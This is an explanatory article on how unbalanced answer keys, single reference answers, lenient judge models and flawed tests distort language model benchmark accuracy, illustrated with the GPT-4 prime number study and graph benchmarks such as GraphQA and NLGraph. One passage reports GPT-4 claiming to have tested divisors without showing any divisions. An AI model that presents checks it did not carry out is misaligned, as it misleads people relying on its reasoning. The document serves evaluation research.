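# Balanced answers and unique solutions in language model benchmarks

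## How the answer key affects an accuracy score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, that researchers use to measure and compare language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An answer key lists the answers that count as correct for each item, and a grader, usually a short program, compares each response with the key. If a benchmark has N items, and xⱼ is 1 when the grader accepts the response to item j and 0 otherwise, the model's accuracy is (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

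Accuracy in this sense measures agreement with the answer key, which is close to correctness but sometimes differs from it. One item in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, asks what Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items they reviewed were faulty. More than nine out of ten of those had grading problems, and the rest had ambiguous questions or wrong keys. Such faults can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before a revision of the benchmark and second from the top after it.

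Two faults in an answer key can make an accuracy score misleading. If one answer is correct far more often than the others, a model can score well by always giving that answer, whatever the question. The score can also depend partly on chance when a question has several right answers but the key lists only one, because the model may happen to give a right answer that isn't listed.

Many of the clearest examples of both faults come from questions about graphs, which programs can generate by the thousand. A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a directed graph, every edge also has a direction. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting node without using any edge twice, and in a directed graph it must follow each edge's direction. The edges A–B, B–C and C–A form a cycle, and deleting any one of them leaves a graph with no cycle.

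### A model that ignores the question

Let p be the share of items whose keyed answer is yes, and suppose a model says yes with probability q whatever the question. It is right with probability q on a yes item and with probability 1 − q on a no item, so its expected accuracy is

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.82, this becomes A = 0.18 + 0.64q. A model that always says yes (q = 1) gets 82%, one that always says no (q = 0) gets 18%, and one that flips a coin (q = 0.5) gets 50% on average. The highest of these scores, 82%, is the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common correct answer. With p = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), so q cancels and every such model has an expected accuracy of 50%.

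The same formula can be written as A = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). The score differs from one half only if one answer is more common than the other in both the key and the model's responses, and it is above one half if the same answer is more common in both. In the extreme case of p = 1, every correct answer is yes, as in a 2023 test of GPT-4 on prime numbers.

The figure of 0.82 comes from a real benchmark in *Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023), which tested whether Google's PaLM 62B could tell if randomly generated graphs contained a cycle. In the test, 81.96% of the graphs did. Without worked examples in the prompt, PaLM averaged 76.0% over nine ways of writing the graph out as text, six points below the majority baseline of always answering yes.

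A second experiment in the same work gives an estimate of q. The complete graphs in it, which have an edge between every pair of nodes, all contained a cycle, so accuracy on them is q. PaLM scored 91.7%. Path graphs, whose nodes form a single line, never contain a cycle, so accuracy on them is 1 − q. PaLM scored 5.9% on these, which puts q at about 94%, so it reported a cycle slightly more often when there was none. With these two values of q and p = 0.82, the formula predicts an accuracy of 77% to 78% on random graphs, and the measured accuracy was 76.3%. The prediction assumes that every response was a clear yes or no, and that the random graphs in the second experiment had the same share of cycles as those in the first. Still, the score can be explained without any reasoning about graphs.

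When Fatemi and colleagues added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, PaLM's accuracy rose to 19.7% on path graphs and fell to 69.3% on complete graphs, so it was now answering yes perhaps 70% to 80% of the time. Its answers had become less one-sided, but the correct answers for the random graphs were mostly yes, so its accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 61.2%.

The result for a balanced key extends to any number of options. Suppose there are k options, option i is correct on a share pᵢ of the items, and the model picks it with probability qᵢ regardless of the question. Expected accuracy is then

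A = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

If the key is balanced, every pᵢ equals 1/k. Because the qᵢ add up to 1, the sum reduces to A = 1/k. On a balanced four-option test, "always C", a random pick and a fixed rotation through the letters all have an expected accuracy of 25%. If the key is not balanced, the best policy that ignores the question is to always give the most common answer. The derivation covers only choices that have no connection with the question, so a model that uses clues in the wording of the options can beat 1/k even on a perfectly balanced test.

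These are expected values, and the spread around them is also informative. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark with a cycle task in which exactly half the graphs had a cycle. Without worked examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50.00% on the 150 easy, 600 medium and 400 hard items. Flipping a coin would also average 50%, but would give exactly half in all three groups only about once in 12,000 attempts. Giving the same answer every time would always produce that result, so it is the most likely explanation. On a key like the one PaLM faced, the same behaviour would have scored either 82% or 18%, and a reader could have mistaken the model for a good reasoner or a strangely bad one. With worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 rose to 80%, 70% and 61%. Because the key was balanced,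 favouring one answer cannot alone explain those gains.

### What balance does for a model that can solve some of the items

Few models ignore the question altogether. More realistically, a model solves some items and guesses on the rest. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of the items, spread evenly over yes and no, and on the rest one always guesses yes and the other always guesses no. If 82% of the correct answers are yes (p = 0.82), the first model's expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.82, or 89%, and the second's is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.18, or 51%, although they are equally skilled. A model with no skill that always says yes would beat the second one by 31 points. On a balanced key, both skilled models would have an expected accuracy of 70%.

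A lopsided key therefore inflates the scores of models whose answer bias (a tendency to give one answer more often than others, whatever the question) favors the key's most common answer, and deflates the scores of the rest. Balancing the key stops the bias from raising or lowering scores on average, but doesn't remove the bias itself. Scores also still include lucky guesses, which account for 30 percentage points of the 70% above.

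Models differ in which answer they favor, so a lopsided key can distort their scores in different directions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "must". Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right on 94% of the items where yes was correct and on under 10% of those where no was correct. Granite 3.2 8B showed the opposite pattern, with 29% on the yes items and 89% on the no items. Their overall scores of 55% and 61% don't show this difference. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results describe quick answers.

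Large models also showed gaps, though the cause is less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 25 points higher on items whose answer was "no" than on items whose answer was "yes", but nearly all of that gap came from negated questions such as "Does it not follow that…?" On plainly worded questions, its two accuracies were within about two points, so a single q is a simplification for a model like that.

Other work finds the same variety. In *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise strings from a language described in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did much better on the positive items, while GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did better on the negative ones, so the direction differed even among one company's models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "no" in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. The question format also contributes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language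 Models* (2025) reports that turning neutral A/B questions in English into yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, points out that a "yes" can reflect a judgment about the proposition, a preference for the word, or a preference for whichever option comes first. It found that such biases were widespread and that their kind varied between models. There is no standard way to correct scores from an unbalanced answer key.

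### One keyed answer among several right ones

The second fault usually pushes scores down. The answer stored in the key is the reference answer, and a grader that uses exact match accepts only that answer, after any stated clean-up of format. Suppose a model answers a share t of the items correctly, and its correct answers match the reference answer with probability r. If the reference answers are all correct, the model's exact-match accuracy is t × r, which is at most t. For example, if every item has five correct answers and a model that always answers correctly is equally likely to give any of them, it scores 20%.

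Some questions have several right answers. A directed graph, for instance, often has more than one topological order, meaning an ordering of its nodes in which every edge points from an earlier node to a later one. More often, a question has one right answer that can be written in several ways. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on current Australian clinical policy, manually reviewed items on which models were marked wrong both with and without the relevant policy text. The models' answers were often right. One model wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another used an en dash in a range of numbers where the key had a hyphen.

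The wording of a question can also lead a model to give an answer that the key doesn't accept. SecEval, a cybersecurity test, has 927 questions with more than one correct option and gives credit only for the complete set. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that eight models named only one option on 10% to 33% of those questions. Some of these responses were wrong, but others named a correct option and still got zero, including on questions phrased as if one answer were enough.

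Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and tests that fit only one particular solution also mark other correct solutions wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently. About 82 of the 138 had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct repair with any other function name failed. Because the audit covered only tasks on which o3 struggled, the proportion of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

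### How scores become too high

Exact match against a correct reference answer cannot accept a wrong response, but it can reject a right one that is worded differently. To accept right answers in any wording, many benchmarks now use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade responses. A judge can inflate the accuracy score by accepting wrong responses. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten judge models on 600 questions from a very hard exam, giving them a response and the verified answer for each question. The judges' verdicts were correct 96.5% of the time on average. Accepting a wrong response accounted for 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt.

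At an error rate of 3.5%, the minimal prompt would add a net of about two points to a model's score, and the detailed prompt would add almost nothing. Both effects are small compared with that of a lopsided key. The judges differed widely, though. On items where nearly all of them agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting correct ones, so changing the judge can turn a score that is too high into one that is too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also took the correct verdict for 553 of the 600 items from the judges' own near-unanimous vote, so a mistake that almost all the judges shared would not be detected.

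A checker, a program that tests whether a response meets the conditions of the question, inflates scores when it tests too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Many of these tasks had tests that were too strict. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out for any particular model.

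Finally, a model may be familiar with whatever produced the key. This can raise r in the expression t × r without making the model any better at the task, because the model has learned which of the right answers the key accepts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible to solve as described. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not in the description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. Knowing which answer the key accepts can only raise a score towards t, which is unfair to other models but does not overstate the model's ability. A model that saw the solution in training can score above t, because it no longer needs to solve the problem.

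## The GPT-4 prime number test, where every answer was yes

The case of p = 1, where every correct answer is yes, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of its tests asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. In the paper's first version, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

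All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model's score was how often it answered yes, and a program that printed "yes" without reading the number would have scored 100%. The scores show that GPT-4's answers had almost reversed in three months, which was the kind of change the researchers were looking for. But the test didn't measure whether either version could distinguish primes from composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves.

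Much of the press took the scores as a measure of ability. Digital Trends converted the percentages into 488 correct answers in March and 12 in June, and reproduced a Twitter post that called the June version "objectively worse". Popular Science ran the headline *ChatGPT’s accuracy has gotten worse, study shows*. In *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune that the researchers had repeatedly asked about a single number, 17077. That number was only the example printed in the paper.

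Some users had already complained that ChatGPT was getting worse, and a few thought OpenAI was doing it on purpose to sell subscriptions. The German broadcaster DW reported that the study backed up their complaints. Others had doubts, including the software developer Willison (2023), who thought people were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

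### The same question about composite numbers

Before the end of the month, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* used 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the same range as the primes. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so that a model could not get the answer by a quick check such as looking at the last digit.

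The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these composites prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and that the update changed which answer the model guessed without removing a skill. If each GPT-4 version treated these composites and primes alike, both would score 50% on an equal mix, and the 95-point fall would disappear.

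Their argument also relies on a distinction between capability, what a model is able to do, and behavior, what it does in response to a given prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that companies don't repeat for an existing model. Regular updates use fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and can change behavior a great deal. They suggest that the switch may have happened because fine-tuning exposed one version to more questions about primes and another to more about composites. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not published the training data. They also point out that fine-tuning can suppress a capability, and that a suppressed capability may seem little different from a lost one to a user whose prompts stop working.

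The written reasoning gave Narayanan and Kapoor another reason for doubt. When asked about 19997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139 as possible divisors, then stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any divisions. The two would have accepted a list of remainders as clear evidence that the model had checked, but they admit that the line between checking and pretending to check is blurry.

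### Where the 500 primes came from

Chen and colleagues took the primes from a study in which it made sense for every question to have the same correct answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models invent false facts to defend a wrong answer even when they can recognize those facts as false. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, though that product is 9685. Asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no.

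The researchers needed wrong answers that included a claim they could check. A model that wrongly calls a prime composite will usually give a factorization, whereas one that wrongly calls a composite prime has no such specific claim to give. The researchers therefore picked 500 primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer was always "yes". In two other sets of 500 questions, about US senators and flight connections, the correct answer was always "no", so that a wrong answer would name a particular senator or flight.

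When asked directly, GPT-4 was wrong about 374 of the 500 primes. In 346 of those cases (92.5%), it rejected its own false factors when asked about them separately. This main result is calculated only from the wrong answers, so it doesn't matter that the correct answer was always yes. The study's accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT on all three sets, but every question in a set had the same correct answer, so this could reflect a stronger bias towards the wrong one. GPT-4 said no too often about primes and yes too often about senators and flights, so the bias was not towards a particular word.

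When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4's errors on the primes fell from 374 to 37, and errors by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, fell from 339 to 2. Because the test included no composites, there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from better checking and how much from a new tendency to answer "prime".

Researchers have continued to use test sets of this design. *SCE* (2025), which aims to make language models' output more reliable, uses 500 primes from the same range and pairs them with artificial wrong answers that read "No, it is not a prime number." On this set, a method for detecting false answers could succeed just by looking for the word "no".

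### The revised test

Chen and colleagues responded to the criticism by changing the test. The changelog of their public repository, *LLM Drifts*, dates the expanded version to August 1, 2023, two weeks after the first release. The new test kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn uniformly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The revised paper also included a confusion matrix for each model version, a table that counts the answers separately for primes and composites. They give the following accuracies:

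| Model version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's drop in accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33, and GPT-3.5's gain shrank from 79 points to 27. The version that Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) published in the Harvard Data Science Review keeps the new GPT-4 figures, rounded to 84% and 51%.

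The paper gives the total share of numbers that the June version of GPT-4 called composite as 49.9% + 48.8% = 99.7%, but the sum is 98.7%. The matrix for the March version of GPT-3.5 shows 14.8% of the primes identified correctly, twice the 7.4% in the first version of the paper, although the other three scores on primes are unchanged. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that both models called most numbers composite whether or not they were.

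The March version of GPT-4 scored 84% on 1,000 questions. Because the answer key was now balanced, this score means that the model's answers depended on the numbers. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had described all four versions as equally bad.

### Why 84% is possible without testing for primes

Both results can be right, because the two sets of composites differ greatly in difficulty. Most composites are easy to recognize. A number above 5 that ends in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 cannot be prime, and neither can a larger number whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Counting all 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000 shows how few of them require more work:

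| Easiest way to recognize the composite | Composites in the range | Share | Expected in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit is even or 5 | 11,401 | 67.4% | 337 |
| Digits add up to a multiple of 3 | 2,532 | 15.0% | 75 |
| Smallest prime factor is between 7 and 29 | 2,068 | 12.2% | 61 |
| No prime factor below 30 | 906 | 5.4% | 27 |

Narayanan and Kapoor took all 500 of their composites from the last row. In the revised test, about 27 composites, or one in nineteen, would have come from that row.

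A simple rule could answer "composite" if a number's last digit is even or 5, and "prime" otherwise. It would get every prime in the test right and 67.4% of the composites, for an expected accuracy of 83.7%. The March version of GPT-4 scored 84.0%. The same rule gets all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong, so it would score 50% on a test that combined them with an equal number of primes.

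The match also holds for the two halves of the test. Suppose the model recognized composites by their last digit and called everything else prime 97.6% of the time, as it did with the primes. It would then get about 68% of the composites right. It actually got 70.4% right, and a two-point difference in a sample of 500 could easily be chance.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the last digit. A model that tried dividing by several small primes and often made mistakes could get the same score, and the examples in the August text of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* fit both explanations. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but it said 4323 was not divisible by 3, when 4323 = 3 × 1441. The researchers also read its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.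 The last-digit rule would get six or seven out of eight right on average, so the sample is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

The March version failed on 148 of the 500 composites, but only about 27 of the 500 would have had no prime factor below 30. So at least 120 or so of its failures were probably on numbers that a few short divisions would have shown to be composite. Chen and colleagues have released all the responses needed to sort the errors by smallest prime factor, which would show where the model's checking broke down.

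Each side's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than its wording suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that neither version of GPT-4 could identify composites without small factors, so the update could not have removed that skill. Their test could not show whether a model recognizes easy composites, because they had deliberately excluded them. In the revised test, the March version recognized many easy composites while accepting nearly all the primes, and the June version, given the same prompt, rejected almost everything. Performance on ordinary numbers did fall, but this is not evidence that GPT-4 had ever been good at testing for primes, since a rule based on one digit does about as well as the March version.

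Balancing the answer key prevented a model from scoring well by always answering "yes", but choosing the composites at random left another shortcut. Most random composites can be distinguished from primes at a glance, so they are a poor test of whether a model can carry out a primality test. They are still a reasonable choice for studying how a model handles the numbers people are likely to ask about.

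### The change in step-by-step answers

Chen and colleagues themselves attributed the fall to the June version of GPT-4 mostly no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". In the revised test, the instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

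Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers but thought they did not change the main issue, because even the longer responses did not carry out the check. The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. In the snowballing study, GPT-4 rejected most primes when it answered at once and accepted most of them when it reasoned first. If the June version had stopped reasoning before it answered, that would roughly explain the switch from "prime" to "composite". But the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the two studies used different prompts, and GPT-4 in the snowballing study accepted a quarter of the primes even when it answered at once, ten times the June version's share.

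For GPT-3.5, whether the answer came before or after the reasoning seems to have mattered most. The March version tended to answer first. Asked about 17077, it began with "[No]", went through a series of divisors and concluded that the number was prime, but the response counted as wrong because "[No]" was taken as its answer. The June version reasoned first and then answered "[Yes]". Zhang and colleagues, who read the step-by-step responses by hand, had found ChatGPT wrong on only 2 of the same 500 primes. Much of the difference between that result and a score of 7.4% probably came from the prompt and from which part of the response counted as the answer.

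The evidence for a wider change in behavior also includes a test in which the models counted the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between March and June. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. This is better evidence of a loss in performance than the all-prime test, because the answer is a count and the March version could not have done well by always saying yes. But the June version answered "one" most of the time, so its 35.2% accuracy probably depends heavily on how often one was correct.

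Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. Some of their evidence comes from strict grading. In a test that asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of responses that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% for the March version to 0.5% for the June version, because the June version capitalized the first letter. In a test of 50 programming problems, the share of solutions that ran and passed as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the March version still passed 52% of the problems and the June version passed 70%.

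## Balancing yes and no answers in generated questions

The prime number test had a lopsided answer key because the researchers reused questions that others had chosen for a different purpose. A key can also become lopsided by accident when a program generates the questions, as with questions about graphs. The program makes a random graph, computes the answer and stores both, so the share of yes answers depends on the generator's settings. The first step in balancing such a test is to run the generator with its intended settings and count the yes and no answers.

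### Why random graphs usually contain a cycle

In GraphQA, a benchmark by Fatemi and colleagues, the answer is yes for 81.96% of the cycle questions. For the edge questions, which ask whether two named nodes share an edge, the answer is no in 53.96% of cases.

Both figures follow from how the program makes a graph. It gives the graph between 5 and 20 nodes, picks an edge probability at random between 0 and 1, and then joins each pair of nodes with that probability. The average probability is one half, so the answer to about half of the edge questions is yes.

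Cycles are much more common because a graph needs few edges to have one. Among n nodes there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a graph without a cycle has at most n − 1 edges. When the edge probability is uniform between 0 and 1, every number of edges from 0 to N is equally likely. Only n of these N + 1 numbers allow a graph without a cycle, so

share of graphs with a cycle ≥ 1 − n/(N + 1).

This means at least 54% of graphs with 5 nodes contain a cycle, as do at least 78% with 10 nodes and 89% with 20 nodes. The exact shares are a little higher, at 59% for 5 nodes and 83% for 10, because sparse graphs sometimes contain a cycle too. The natural rate therefore depends on graph size, which matters later when the questions are split into difficulty levels.

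### GraphQA scores compared with a constant answer

Models' scores should be compared with a baseline for the questions they actually answered. GraphQA's test set has 500 graphs, and 81.96% of 500 is 409.8, which isn't a whole number, so the published ratio must describe some other set of graphs. *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (2024) provides a baseline for the test set. One of its comparison methods put the same trained sequence of numbers before every question and gave the language model no information about the graph, so the model could only learn which answer was most common. It scored 83.2% on cycles and 54.4% on edges, or 416 and 272 of the 500 test questions.

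PaLM 62B's average of 76.0% on cycles was therefore seven points below the majority baseline, not six, and even with the best way of writing out the graph it reached only 82.0%. On edge questions, Fatemi and colleagues tried nine ways of writing out the graph with each of five kinds of prompt. All 45 combinations scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The larger PaLM 2 L scored the same 83.2% on cycles with eight of the nine graph formats, and 83.8% with the ninth, so it probably answered yes nearly every time. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", its average fell to 22.4%, and with one format it scored 0.2%. Its default answer seems to have switched from yes to no. Fatemi and colleagues suggest instead that such simple tasks don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, which seems a less likely explanation for so large a fall.

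A switch can be only part of the explanation. A model that always said no would be right about the 84 test graphs without a cycle and score 16.8%, but PaLM 2 L scored lower than that with six of the nine formats. A score of 0.2% means one correct answer out of 500. Many of its responses probably contained no answer that the grader could recognize. Its results on a task without yes or no answers support this. When asked how many edges a node had, the model was right about half the time with a plain prompt in those six formats, but at most 1.2% of the time with the step-by-step prompt.

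Systems trained on the task can also end up giving a constant answer. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) trained several neural networks on GraphQA. One of them, a graph convolutional network, scored 83.2% on cycles after both 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. Another, GIN, scored 98.8% with the smaller training set and 83.2% with the larger one. Given the baseline for always answering yes, it is more likely that GIN learned from the larger set to say yes to everything than that its skill partly deteriorated.

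The baseline also changes how later results compare. *CodeGraph* (2024), which had a language model write programs to answer the questions, reports 92.1% on cycles, against 85.3% for a plain prompt. The plain prompt beat a constant yes by about two points, and writing programs beat it by about nine. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025), GraphWiz, a model trained on graph problems, scored 95.4% on GraphQA's cycle questions but counted the nodes correctly in only 13.0% of graphs. If the test graphs were the same, GraphWiz's cycle score was about 12 points above a constant yes.

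Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in NLGraph, where text-davinci-003 apparently gave the same answer to every cycle question and scored only 50%. Balancing the answers also makes skill easier to detect. On NLGraph's easy connectivity questions, which ask whether a path joins two nodes, text-davinci-003 scored 83.81% with a plain prompt, 34 points above the baseline. A similar score on GraphQA's version of the task would not demonstrate skill, because the method that never saw the graph scored 83.8%.

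### Discarding, editing and building graphs to order

The simplest way to balance the answer key is to discard surplus questions. For connectivity questions, Wang and colleagues picked pairs of nodes at random and kept equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs. If a share s of the generated questions have the rarer answer, a balanced set of M questions requires generating about M/(2s) questions. For 500 cycle questions at GraphQA's natural rate, that means generating about 1,390 graphs and discarding about 890.

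Discarding questions wastes little time when a program can find each answer in a fraction of a second, but it can waste a lot when the answer takes long to compute or one answer is very rare. Discarding also doesn't remove the other differences between the two groups. The graphs without a cycle are still mostly small or sparse, and the graphs with a cycle are still mostly dense.

Editing a graph so that its answer changes avoids some of this. For the cycle task, Wang and colleagues used random graphs without cycles as the "no" items and added random edges to them to make the "yes" items. Each edited graph has the same number of nodes as its original, so the number of nodes no longer predicts the answer. The program must check the answer again after each edit, because an edge that joins two separate parts of a graph doesn't create a cycle. The main drawback is that the edited graphs have more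 edges, so the number of edges can predict the answer.

The third method is to build the graphs for each answer separately, with a rule that guarantees the answer. *Less is More* (Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a test that asks whether one node can be reached from another. The program placed all the nodes on one large cycle when the answer was yes and divided them between two smaller cycles when it was no. Both kinds of graph have as many edges as nodes, so counting edges doesn't reveal the answer. The program also chose the questions so that, in a graph of n nodes, following n/2 steps was enough to find either answer.

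This test exposed a weakness that a balanced set of ordinary random graphs had not. Shirai and colleagues trained a small language model, Phi-4-Mini, to answer reachability questions without writing out its search. It scored 95% to 96% on new graphs of the kinds it had trained on, but 48% on the test's cycles. A version trained to write out each step of the search scored 99% on the same cycles. Half the answers were yes in both tests, so the first model must have learned something that worked on the ordinary graphs but was not a general method for finding paths.

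Graphs built to specification cover only a narrow family of graphs. A model that does well on large cycles may still fail on other structures, so such a set works better as an addition to random graphs than as a replacement.

When one answer to a question is very rare, balancing yes and no requires changing which graphs are used. Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphOmni*, added questions about Hamiltonian cycles, which visit every node exactly once and return to the start. Four of their seven graph generators rarely produce graphs with such a cycle, so they used only the other three and made half the answers yes and half no.

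Although yes and no were the correct answers equally often, yes was harder to get right because a model also had to give a valid cycle, while a no required no evidence. On the hardest level, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 55.6% overall but only 18.5% on the graphs that had a Hamiltonian cycle, which implies about 93% on the rest. Because the answers were balanced, always answering no would have scored 50%. The separate score for graphs with a cycle shows that o4-mini did only slightly better than that because it rarely found one. Each level had only 18 graphs, although the models saw them in many formats, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between the two kinds of graph.

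### Limiting the most common answer in numeric questions

A question such as "How many nodes does the graph contain?" can have dozens of answers, and making them all equally common would take a great many graphs. Shirai and colleagues instead set a limit on how often any one answer could occur. They did so because of GraphQA's 82% rate of cycles, and applied similar limits to their training and test data:

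| Task | Type of answer | Largest share for any one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | Number | 10% |
| Node degree (edges leaving a node) | Number | 15% |
| Reachability by depth-first search | Yes or no | 50% |
| Reachability by breadth-first search | Yes or no | 50% |
| Edge existence | Yes or no | 50% |
| Edge count | Number | 5% |
| Shortest path | List of nodes | 15% (for the length of the path) |
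| Cycle through a given node | Yes or no | 50% |

Limiting each answer to at most 50% of a yes/no question's instances forces an exact balance between yes and no. For numeric questions, a limit doesn't force exact balance, but it still caps the accuracy of guessing. A model that ignores the question does best by always giving the most common answer, so a 10% limit keeps its expected accuracy at or below 10%. That limit also requires at least ten different answers.

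The limit doesn't spread the answers evenly. The graphs in the main test had 20 to 100 nodes, and if all 81 sizes were equally common, each would account for only 1.2% of the answers. A model that never reads the exact number but can tell a long list of edges from a short one could guess better than the limit suggests, because it would be choosing among fewer likely answers.

Applying the limits to the training data as well discourages a system from favoring one answer. If 82% of the training graphs have a cycle, a system can reduce its errors considerably just by learning to answer yes, as the graph convolutional network seems to have done.

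Balancing the answers skewed the mix of graphs. The program rejected a new question whenever its answer had already reached the limit, and some kinds of graph produce the same answer repeatedly. In a path graph with directed edges, nearly every node has exactly one edge leaving it. Once "1" had filled its 15% of the node-degree questions, the program could hardly use path graphs for that task. Scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have many edges and most have few, give more varied answers, and Shirai and colleagues report that they made up nearly 60% of the training data. The exact share is uncertain because the counts in their table add up to 17,624 graphs, while the training set had 12,000.

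One way to avoid this is to set a quota for each kind of graph as well as a limit for each answer. These two requirements can conflict, as they do for path graphs and node degree. The designer then has to drop that combination or accept a less even split between yes and no answers.

### Balance within each size, type and level

A key can be perfectly balanced overall and still be lopsided in every part of the test. Suppose a program makes 1,000 graphs with 5 nodes and 1,000 with 10 nodes by GraphQA's method. On average, 410 of the small graphs and 166 of the large ones have no cycle, 576 in total. To balance the key, the program keeps all of these and a random 576 of the 1,424 graphs that have a cycle. The expected result is:

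| Size of graph | Cycle | No cycle | Score for always "yes" | Score for always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes | 239 | 410 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 nodes | 337 | 166 | 67% | 33% |
| Both | 576 | 576 | 50% | 50% |

Answering no for every 5-node graph and yes for every 10-node graph gets 747 of the 1,152 questions right, or 65%, without using the edges.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between graph sizes. The accuracy of a model that always says no would fall from 63% to 33% as the graphs grew, and a reader would probably conclude that larger graphs were too hard for it, while a model that always says yes would seem to improve. If a benchmark bases its easy, medium and hard levels on size, as NLGraph and GraphOmni do, the differences in accuracy between levels could come entirely from changes in the proportion of correct answers that are yes or no.

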